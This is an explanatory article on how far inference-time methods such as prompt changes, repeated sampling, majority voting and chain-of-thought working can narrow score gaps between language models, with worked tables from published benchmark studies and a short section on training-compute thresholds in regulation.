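# Model capability and inference-time compute: how far prompts, sampling and voting can close a capability gap

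## What is a capability gap, and what can be changed without retraining?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build these models in many sizes and at very different costs, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks when both are run the same way. If one model solves 60% of the problems and the other solves 40%, the gap is 20 percentage points.

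The obvious way to raise the lower score is to train a better model, but that is slow and expensive. A user has cheaper options, such as rewording the question, asking it fifty times and keeping the most common answer, running the answers through a test, or letting the model work for an hour instead of a minute. These are called inference-time methods, because "inference" means running a trained model. They change how someone uses the model without changing its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Such methods can raise a score a great deal, but a weaker model may still not match a stronger one, since anyone running the stronger model can use them too.

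### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over until the answer ends. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to generate text, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product with one factor per token:

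p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. One unlucky token early in a calculation can therefore spoil everything after it, and two runs on the same question can end in different answers.

Training sets these probabilities. A developer chooses the number of parameters (also called weights), assembles a body of text, and runs an optimisation that adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the text well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides training into two stages, pretraining on raw text and then reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good output and learns skills such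 as solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant.

After training, a user can still control the input text and how the software samples from the probabilities. The main sampling setting is temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes sampling more random and a lower one makes it more predictable. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The top-scoring token has a 67% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2. The extreme case is greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, so repeating a question gives the same answer and has no benefit.

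### Four kinds of inference-time method

Of the changes possible without retraining, adjusting the prompt or the sampling settings takes the least compute. A user might add a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason step by step before answering, though both make the model read or write more tokens.

Another approach is to draw more samples and then choose among them. This involves both coverage and selection, which people often confuse. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Selection means choosing one of the sampled answers to return without being told which is correct. Even when coverage is high, the returned answer can be wrong if selection misses the correct sample.

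The simplest form of selection is majority voting, or self-consistency, which returns the most common answer among the samples, even if it has less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of its samples and spreads the other 70% over dozens of different mistakes. Voting will almost certainly return the right answer. But if 40% of the samples share one mistake, voting returns that mistake, and more samples only make this more certain. As samples accumulate, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches, but cannot exceed, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, which is called the modal ceiling.

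Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one that a verifier rates highest, so it can select a correct answer even if it appeared only once. The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the verifier, which can be anything that judges whether an answer is correct, such as unit tests for a program, a proof checker, or another model.

The third option is to let the model work longer on a single attempt. This became much more useful with reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) dates these models to an OpenAI release in late 2024. Turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model requires training, so it is not an inference-time method, but choosing how long the finished model may think is. The usual limit is a token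 budget, the number of tokens a model may read and write on one task. Budgets vary widely. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a typical published evaluation allows about 64,000 tokens per question. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, allowed 5 million, nearly 80 times as many.

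Finally, a developer can build a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, retries and control flow. Welleck and colleagues give a toy example in a few lines of code, which asks a model to prove a theorem five times by contradiction and five times by induction, then to choose the best of the ten proofs. Real harnesses also let the model run code, search files and recover from errors. McFadyen and colleagues' harness replaced the older part of a long session with a summary written by the model, so that work could continue past the amount of text the model can take in at once.

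The four kinds overlap. The theorem program, for example, varies the prompt, draws samples and selects among them, all inside a small harness. The boundary between these methods and retraining is clearer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys a wider family of improvements, grouped into tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data. Many of its examples involve fine-tuning, a short burst of extra training that changes the weights, so they fall outside the definition used here. Best-of-N with a trained verifier is a borderline case. It qualifies because the model writing the answers is unchanged, but the verifier's training should be counted among the resources the method uses.

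### How much of the gap has closed?

It is tempting to measure success by setting the improved weak model against the strong model as it comes:

share of gap closed = (weak model with the method − weak model alone) / (strong model alone − weak model alone)

In an invented example, a weak model scores 40 alone and a strong model scores 60. A method that raises the weak model to 50 closes half of the 20-point gap if the strong model goes without it. If the strong model also uses the method and reaches 68, the gap is 18 points, which is 2 points narrower than before.

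Published results can look worse than that. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained three of Google's general-purpose models further on mathematical text and named the results Minerva. These models are very old by current standards, but they suit this comparison because the paper gives scores with and without majority voting for every size. The table compares the version with 8 billion parameters (8B) with the one with 62 billion (62B). The last three columns come from simple arithmetic on the published scores.

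| Benchmark | 8B alone | 8B, voting | 62B alone | 62B, voting | Share of gap closed | Gap, both alone | Gap, both voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school mathematics) | 14.1% | 25.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 84% | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 7.7% | 12.5% | 12.9% | 23.5% | 92% | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| GSM8k (word problems) | 16.2% | 28.4% | 52.4% | 68.5% | 34% | 36.2 | 40.1 |
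| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 35.6% | 43.4% | 53.9% | 63.5% | 43% | 18.3 | 20.1 |

On MATH, the small model appears to make up 84% of its deficit when only it uses voting. When both models get 256 votes per problem, the deficit grows from 13.5 points to 18. The gap also widens on the other three benchmarks, but the MMLU-STEM voting runs also switched to a step-by-step prompt, so the increase there can't be attributed to voting alone.

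The measure also swings widely when the two models start close together. OCWCourses has 272 problems, so the 92% amounts to 13 problems out of a difference of 14. The measure can also exceed 100%. On MATH, the 62B model with voting scores 43.4% and the 540-billion-parameter version without voting scores 33.6%, so voting closes 263% of the gap. With voting over only 64 samples, compared with the smaller model's 256, the largest model scores 50.3% and regains the lead.

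Whether voting widened the gap on MATH depends on the scale. The gap grew in percentage points, partly because both models' scores moved further from zero, where there was little room for a difference. Measured in odds (the share right divided by the share wrong), the 62B model's lead hardly changed, at about 2.3 times the 8B model's odds both with and without voting. Voting did not close anywhere near 84% of the gap on either scale.

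Davidson and colleagues use another measure, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. It allows comparison across benchmarks with different units, and they estimate that step-by-step prompting has a gain of more than 9 on many of them. But it has the same limitation, because it compares an enhanced model with a bigger one that lacks the enhancement.

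### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Both models should get the same method, especially when the method favours one of them. Davidson and colleagues note, for example, that step-by-step prompting typically helps bigger models more. McFadyen and colleagues made the comparison carefully in their main experiment, running three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI through one harness with the same prompts and token budgets. Even this doesn't guarantee that each model performs at its best, as they acknowledge, because a shared set-up can suit one model and hinder another.

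Both models should also get the same compute, or cost the same to run. Sample counts are a poor measure of either because the compute per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. One answer from Minerva 62B takes about seven times the compute of an equally long answer from the 8B model. The 8B model's 256 votes therefore used about 35 times the compute of the single 62B answer that they nearly matched in accuracy.

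If each model gets 256 votes, the larger one uses seven times as much compute, so a comparison using the same method may not be a comparison at equal compute. At equal compute, the 62B model would get about 35 votes. It would probably keep most of its lead, since Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 samples already gave 97% of the accuracy of very large votes on MATH. But in other cases, a comparison at a single setting can favor either model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting score against compute over a wide shared range and comparing models at equal compute.

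The last condition is that neither model has access to correct answers or a verifier that a real user would lack. Coverage violates this condition when the correct sample can be identified only with the answer key. In 256 tries per problem, Minerva 62B produced at least one correct final answer for 84.5% of MATH problems, but voting returned the correct answer for 43.4%, which is the rate a user without the answer key would get. Some of the correct answers counted in the 84.5% also came from bad reasoning. Feedback during the work can violate the condition too. McFadyen and colleagues ran their five main benchmarks twice, once telling the model after each submission whether it was correct, and once telling it only that its answer had been saved. The first setup is realistic for a programmer whose tests come with the task, but not for a doctor with a hard case.

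### Why the question matters

The question matters in everyday use because of money, since a cheap model with fifty samples is a saving only if the samples cost less than one answer from the expensive model. It also matters for evaluation. A low score at a small token budget may reflect the test's set-up, and an evaluator who stops there could judge a model harmless when a patient user can get much more out of it. It matters for regulation too, because some laws sort models by training compute. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the European Union's threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP and the California and New York thresholds at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) on the grounds that training compute is a fair indicator of capability and risk. The indicator is imprecise, however. According to IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*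 (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference compute could make it less precise still. Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that enough of it might raise a model below a threshold to the level of those above, though many techniques of the time hit plateaus first. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no duty attached to inference in the European, British or former US federal regimes. Ruiloba Portilla's data give the thresholds some support, since models with more training compute still scored higher at any given token budget.

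## Why do extra samples find more right answers than voting returns?

Minerva 62B's coverage on MATH was nearly twice its accuracy with voting. Other models show the same pattern, and more sampling usually widens the gap. This is because a problem counts toward coverage if even one of thousands of samples is correct, while voting succeeds only if the correct answer appears more often than any other.

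### Coverage on one problem

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular problem on each try, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being right, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is right) is 63% after 100 samples and 95% after 300. Each extra sample multiplies the chance that every sample is wrong by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially.

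Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from a log of N samples, of which C are correct. They calculate what share of all possible groups of k samples contains at least one correct answer:

estimated pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

This uses the whole log, so it is less noisy than drawing one group of k samples and looking for a success.

### Coverage on a benchmark

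Coverage is an average over a benchmark's easy and hard problems. After k samples, a model has probably solved the problems where p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is well above 1/k, but not those where p is well below it. The miss rate, the share of problems still unsolved, therefore depends on how many problems have a tiny p.

If p, the chance that one sample solves a problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so ten samples leave 9% of the problems unsolved. If p were exactly 50% on every problem, ten samples would leave only 0.1% unsolved, even though single-sample accuracy is 50% in both cases. With the even spread, each halving of the miss rate takes about twice as many samples.

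If very hard problems are more common than that, extra samples help less. When difficulty follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family, the miss rate at large k follows a power law. It is roughly a constant times k^(−α), where a smaller α means more problems with p near zero. Halving the miss rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, which is 16 times as many when α is 0.25.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this explanation on 128 MATH problems with Pythia, a family of small open models. The miss rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average over all problems followed a power law. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that a power law can arise only if the distribution of success rates has the right shape near zero.

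The curves they were explaining came from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). *Large Language Monkeys* drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, it rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of that 57% is probably luck, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers and the scoring ignores the reasoning.

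Brown and colleagues also found that coverage curves for models from one family have about the same shape when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and differ mainly by a sideways shift. A weaker model can therefore match a stronger relative's coverage by drawing some roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's number of samples. When they gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B equal compute, the smaller model had higher coverage on MATH and GSM8K at every budget, while the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

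A system's score can match its coverage when something can pick out the correct sample. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests attached, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek also cost less than one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, compared with 26.7% for $51. These results depend on the tests, which are sometimes wrong.

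### Problems that no budget reaches

If p = 0 for some share of the problems, coverage can only approach 1 minus that share, however many samples the user draws.

p is rarely exactly zero. At any positive temperature, every token has some probability unless the software cuts off unlikely ones, so a model would eventually generate any short program by chance. But a success rate of one in a trillion is zero for practical purposes. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues ran on CodeContests solved any problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, probably because their training text contained less code. A better-trained model is the obvious remedy for this kind of failure.

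A log of failed tries can't prove that a problem is out of reach. Zero successes in 10,000 tries only shows, at 95% confidence, that the chance of success on each try is below about 0.03%. The answer key may also be wrong. Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 tries on only one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and the key had the wrong answer for that problem.

### Where a vote ends up

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting over a model's step-by-step solutions in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions and counted only the final answers. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. They expected correct reasoning to lead to the same answer and mistakes to lead to different ones.

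Extra samples often include a right answer, but voting doesn't check which answer is right. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it. The vote then returns the most probable answer, right or wrong, so accuracy levels off at the modal ceiling, the share of questions on which the most probable answer is right. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that expected voting accuracy approaches this limit exponentially fast.

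In a hypothetical example, a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its other answers vary so widely that none can win the vote. A stronger model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time. The voting figures below come from a normal approximation, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Weaker model, coverage | Weaker model, voting | Stronger model, coverage | Stronger model, voting |
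|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% | 99.7% | 64% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten samples, the two models have almost the same coverage, 97% and 99.7%. But as the number of samples grows, their voting accuracies diverge until the stronger model is almost always right and the weaker one almost always wrong. The accuracy gap grows from 15 points with a single sample to nearly 100 with voting. The weaker model does gain a little at first, because a few samples are enough to outvote the scattered answers but not to reliably separate the two popular ones.

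How quickly a vote settles on the most popular answer depends on how close the leading answers are. If the correct answer has probability p₁ and a more popular wrong answer has probability p₂, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) bounds the chance that a vote of N samples returns the correct answer below exp(−N(√p₂ − √p₁)²). This bound halves about every 97 samples when p₁ is 30% and p₂ is 40%, but about every three samples when they are 10% and 60%. Most votes therefore settle quickly, while a few close ones take hundreds of samples.

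Taking a fixed number of samples per problem is therefore wasteful. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) kept sampling each problem only until one answer had a convincing lead. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten matched a fixed hundred. Stopping early saves money but doesn't raise the maximum accuracy that voting can reach.

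### When more votes lower the score

More votes can lower accuracy on an individual problem, as in the example above. They can also lower accuracy on a whole benchmark if the votes on easy problems settle before the votes on hard ones.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyses questions with two possible answers. On a benchmark where 60% of the questions are easy, with a success rate of 85%, and 40% are hard, with a success rate of 40%, one sample gives an overall accuracy of 67%. Five votes raise it to 71%, because the majority is now right on nearly all the easy questions. Further votes mainly make the majority wrong more often on the hard questions, so accuracy drops to about 70% with eleven votes and approaches 60% with unlimited votes, which is lower than with a single sample. If the easy questions have success rates just above 50% and the hard ones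 are near zero, accuracy can instead fall first and recover later.

The same rise and fall appeared in real data when GPT-3.5 answered 500 fact-checking questions. On one of the hard questions, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

In newer models, though, extra votes don't often seem to lower benchmark scores. Komiyama and colleagues estimated the voting limit for 11 open reasoning models on up to four benchmarks, and the limit was above single-sample accuracy in every case. The usual downside of too many votes is wasted compute.

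### Do the votes need to be independent?

The classic argument for trusting a vote is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century. Suppose jurors choose between two verdicts, and each is independently right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 jurors and about 98% of the time with 101, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the accuracy of the vote approaches zero.

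The theorem applies to each problem separately. A model that averages 77% on a benchmark can still be below 50% on some problems, so an average above 50% doesn't mean that voting will bring the score to 100%.

The theorem is also too pessimistic in one respect, because the correct answer can win with far less than half the votes when there are many possible answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined a released log of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting was right on 45%. More than half of voting's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually gets wrong, where its wrong answers were too scattered for any one of them to outvote the correct answer.

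The other thing the theorem requires is independence. Statisticians have a standard correction for this from survey sampling, where interviewing five people in one household gives less information than interviewing five strangers. Let s be the average success rate, and let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem. The number correct among n attempts has variance

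n s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the price of correlation. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would measure average accuracy equally well:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

No number of attempts is worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, that limit is ten, and 100 attempts are worth about nine.

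Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the logs of Brown and colleagues and found values of ρ between about 0.4 and 0.6. At those values, ten thousand attempts at one problem are worth about two independent ones. This figure does not measure how well voting works, although it makes repeated sampling look ineffective.

Attempts at the same problem are correlated because problems differ in difficulty. If one attempt at a random problem succeeds, the problem is probably easy, so another attempt will probably succeed too. Someone estimating a benchmark score therefore learns much more from trying new problems than from repeating old ones. But the difficulty of other problems is irrelevant to someone who wants the answer to one particular problem.

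Dependence between draws on the same problem could matter. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of the same model on MATH-500 and found a correlation of 0.0007. This isn't surprising, because every sample started from the same prompt with fresh random choices. The result might be quite different if later attempts could read the earlier ones.

The modal ceiling depends only on which answer is most common on each problem, not on either correlation. Suppose a model gets every problem in a benchmark right exactly 30% of the time, with fully independent draws, so both correlations are zero. With enough samples, voting will solve every problem if the errors are spread so thinly that each wrong answer is rarer than the right one, but it will solve none if a single wrong answer comes up 40% of the time on every problem.

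### The measured difference

In the MATH-500 log, Llama-3.2-1B attempted each problem 256 times. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%, voting reached 45%, and coverage reached 88%. So on 43% of the problems, the model produced a correct answer that voting did not return. Voting had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples. Weighted by how often each answer appeared, the 256 attempts at a typical problem gave the equivalent of only about 13 different answers.

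Brown and colleagues had already seen this at a larger scale. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by voting, with a scoring model, and with the two combined. The largest accuracy gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, which is about one more problem solved on a 128-problem test with a hundred times the compute.

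Llama-3-8B often reached these rare correct answers through valid reasoning rather than by guessing the number, at least on easy word problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its correct GSM8K solutions and found valid reasoning in over 90%. On problems the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions they read were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong.

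The gap between voting and perfect selection can be smaller for newer models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition, Komiyama and colleagues took groups of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B. Voting was right 85.4% of the time, and perfect selection would have been right 91.0%. But five samples are likely to miss rare correct answers, so this comparison understates the gap.

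### What voting does to the gap between two models

With enough votes, the gap between two models becomes the difference between their modal ceilings, which single-sample scores don't reliably predict. On AIME 2025, Komiyama and colleagues measured single-sample accuracy of 74.4% for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba. With unlimited voting, they estimated 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 80.0% for Qwen3-14B. This ten-point gap presumably arose because GPT-OSS-20B's errors were more scattered.

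The table applies the gap-closed measure to several pairs. The GSM8K row uses Bay and Yearick's figures, and the others use estimated voting limits from Komiyama and colleagues. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts. The share closed compares the weaker model with voting to the stronger model without voting. The last two columns give the gap in percentage points.

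| Benchmark | Weaker model: alone, voting | Stronger model: alone, voting | Share of gap closed | Gap, both alone | Gap, both voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B: 77%, 87% | Llama-3-70B: 93%, 97% | 63% | 16 | 10 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B: 65.5%, 73.3% | Qwen3-30B: 85.8%, 90.0% | 38% | 20.3 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B: 74.4%, 90.0% | Qwen3-30B: 85.8%, 90.0% | 137% | 11.4 | 0 |
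| GPQA Diamond | Nemotron-Nano-9B: 58.4%, 62.6% | Qwen3-30B: 72.0%, 73.2% | 31% | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS-20B: 64.2%, 72.2% | Qwen3-30B: 72.0%, 73.2% | 103% | 7.8 | 1.0 |

The Llama models are old, but they are included here because all their samples are public. Voting closes 63% of the gap between them if only the smaller model uses it. If both use it, the gap falls from 16 points to 10, a 38% reduction.

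That is better for the weaker model than the Minerva results, where voting widened the gap. But part of the reason is that Llama-3-70B had few errors to correct. It got about nine of the 128 problems wrong without voting and about four with it, while the 8B model went from about 29 wrong to 17. The larger model still eliminated a larger share of its errors. Its odds of being right were about 4 times the smaller model's before voting and nearly 5 times afterwards, although a change of one problem would shift that last figure a lot.

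The GPT-OSS-20B rows are the strongest evidence for voting in these data. With voting applied to both models, its gap to Qwen3-30B vanished on AIME 2025 and shrank to about two questions on GPQA Diamond. This can happen when a weaker model's answers vary between samples but the right answer is already the most common one on most problems. However, a tie on AIME's 30 problems is weak evidence that the models are equal, and both are small. In the Qwen3-4B and Nemotron rows, most of the gap remains because those models' most common answers are wrong too often.

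In Wang and colleagues' original self-consistency experiments, voting helped weak models less than strong ones. It raised the GSM8K accuracy of UL2-20B, the smallest model they tried, by about 3 points, from 4.1% to 7.3%, while PaLM-540B gained 18 points. Since UL2-20B started at only 4.1%, the correct answer can rarely have been the most common one in its samples, which is the one voting selects.

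### Can more varied votes raise the ceiling?

The ceiling comes from the wrong answers the model gives most often, so more varied sampling might raise it by splitting their votes. Bay and Yearick predict that it will, but they don't test this, and the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added different problem-solving instructions to the prompt for each sample. With 100 samples from GPT-4o-mini, this raised coverage on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, from 82% to 90%. Under majority voting, however, their theory predicted no benefit from the extra variety, and they found none in their experiments.

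Pooling votes from different models is more promising. Suppose two models each give the correct answer 35% of the time. Model A gives wrong answer X 45% of the time and wrong answer Y 5% of the time, while model B gives X 5% of the time and Y 45% of the time. Voting with either model alone would select a wrong answer. If their votes are pooled equally, the correct answer wins because it keeps its 35% while X and Y drop to 25% each. If X were the most common answer from both models, pooling would not help.

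Different models seem to make the same mistakes quite often. Bay and Yearick cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models judging other models' work. With that correlation, the formula for effective sample size gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. The formula does describe this vote, because the voters are different models with overlapping weaknesses. By contrast, a report on the AIMO 3 mathematics competition found little correlation between errors in repeated draws from a single model at high temperature.

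Judging and solving problems are different tasks, and Komiyama and colleagues did get some improvement from mixing solvers. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B had a voting limit of 90.0%, and Nemotron-Nano-9B, a small Nvidia model, had a limit of about 73%. A weighted vote of the two reached 93.3%. That is one more problem out of 30 than GPT-OSS-20B's limit, and the weights were chosen on the same 30 problems.

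They ran a fairer test by choosing the weights on the previous year's competition. Of 165 three-model combinations, 106 (64%) matched or beat their strongest member. In the other 36%, voting with the strongest model alone would have done better.

This risk is greater when every model gets an equal vote. *Diversity Matters*, a 2026 study of seven open models that answer questions about images, found only modest gains from voting within one model, because a model that misreads an image tends to misread it the same way every time. Different models made more varied mistakes, but several weak ones could outvote a strong one. Returning the answer of whichever model was most certain beat both the equal vote and the best individual model. Small models can therefore help someone who already has a large one, but the study doesn't show that they could replace it.

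## How much do better prompts and sampling settings add?

A different prompt can change which answer a model gives most often, so it can raise the maximum accuracy that voting can reach. In 2022, adding a single sentence to the prompt could quadruple a model's score on school mathematics. Most such tricks add little to newer models, largely because developers have trained them to do what the tricks used to elicit. A prompt that gives the model missing information about the task can still help a great deal.

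### Why writing out the steps helps

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made it a standard method. The researchers put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its working, and the model copied the pattern. This raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K from about 18% to 57%. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then showed that the examples weren't essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same benchmark.

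*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the right words in the prompt are enough to trigger a step-by-step solution. The model can then use each step when it writes the next one.

Writing out intermediate results matters because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, has 28 layers, and each token passes through them once. Suppose a problem takes eight calculations, each using the result of the one before. A model that must answer immediately has to fit all eight into very few passes. If it writes each result down, it can read that result when it starts the next calculation.

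Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this explanation on three open models, which either had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, or could write up to 2,048 tokens of working. Working added 54 to 68 percentage points to accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, but at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice sets that mostly test knowledge. Direct answers also got worse as problems needed more dependent steps, while accuracy with working stayed about level. This fits the explanation well. A theorem also supports it, but for Qwen-2.5-7B the theorem's guarantee applies only to prompts longer than about 10^(10^34) tokens, so the practical evidence comes from the experiments.

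Kurtulush's scores also show how working affects a capability gap, because two of the models belong to the same family. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B: direct, with working | Qwen-2.5-32B: direct, with working | Gap, both direct | Gap, both with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1%, 91.1% | 39.9%, 93.8% | 16.8 | 2.7 |
| MATH | 16.8%, 84.3% | 31.9%, 87.3% | 15.1 | 3.0 |
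| MMLU | 74.1%, 78.7% | 82.0%, 84.4% | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5%, 90.5% | 94.5%, 95.2% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| HumanEval | 74.4%, 45.7% | 62.2%, 85.4% | −12.2 | 39.7 |

On the two mathematics sets, the small model beats the large one by more than 50 points when only the small model writes out its working. When both do, the gap nearly closes. Some of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, but the large model's odds of answering correctly also fell relative to the small model's, from 2.2 times to 1.5 times on GSM8K and from 2.3 times to 1.3 times on MATH.

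The same prompt can also widen a gap. Llama-3.1-8B trailed Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, by 9 points on GSM8K when they answered directly and by 17.5 when they wrote out their working. On HumanEval, writing out the working lowered the 7B model's score by 29 points and raised the 32B model's by 23. Kurtulush attributes this to size, but three models are too few to be sure.

According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that only models of around 100 billion parameters showed gains, while smaller models wrote fluent nonsense. A 7B model that gains 68 points is an exception, presumably because its developers trained it on far more worked solutions.

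Some evidence suggests that small models can reach the answer without writing out their reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared direct answers with chains of thought on 25 tasks. Using a chain of thought raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 46% to 69%. Adjusting the model's internal state once, before it began a short answer, raised the score to 85%. But they built each adjustment by checking which internal states led to the correct answer on that same question. This requires the answer key, so the 85% is closer to coverage than to a score a user could get.

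### What the phrase adds to newer models

One condition in Kurtulush's comparison forbids the model from writing out its working, which most current models do without being asked. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much "Let's think step by step" adds when nothing restricts how the model answers. On GSM8K, the phrase raised the score of Mathstral-7B, a Mistral model tuned for mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which sometimes gave an answer first and then a justification, rose from 67.3% to 81.4%.

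When both models used the phrase, the gap between Llama and Qwen therefore fell from 21 points to 9.5. Qwen had less to gain because it usually wrote out its working anyway. Mathstral did worse with worked examples, the original form of the method. Its best score with examples from the benchmark's training set was 74.2%, almost ten points below its score with no examples. Pushkin and colleagues think that copying the style of the examples distracts the model from the problem.

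McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, followed the change across three generations of leading models. They tested each prompt on up to 300 true-or-false logic puzzles containing irrelevant statements and premises that contradict common knowledge. Besides a plain question and a step-by-step prompt, they tried prompts that taught a strategy. The one in the table has the model start from the given facts and apply the rules until it reaches the answer.

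| Model | Plain question | Step by step | Taught strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 75% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 86.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 93% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 95.7% | 97% |
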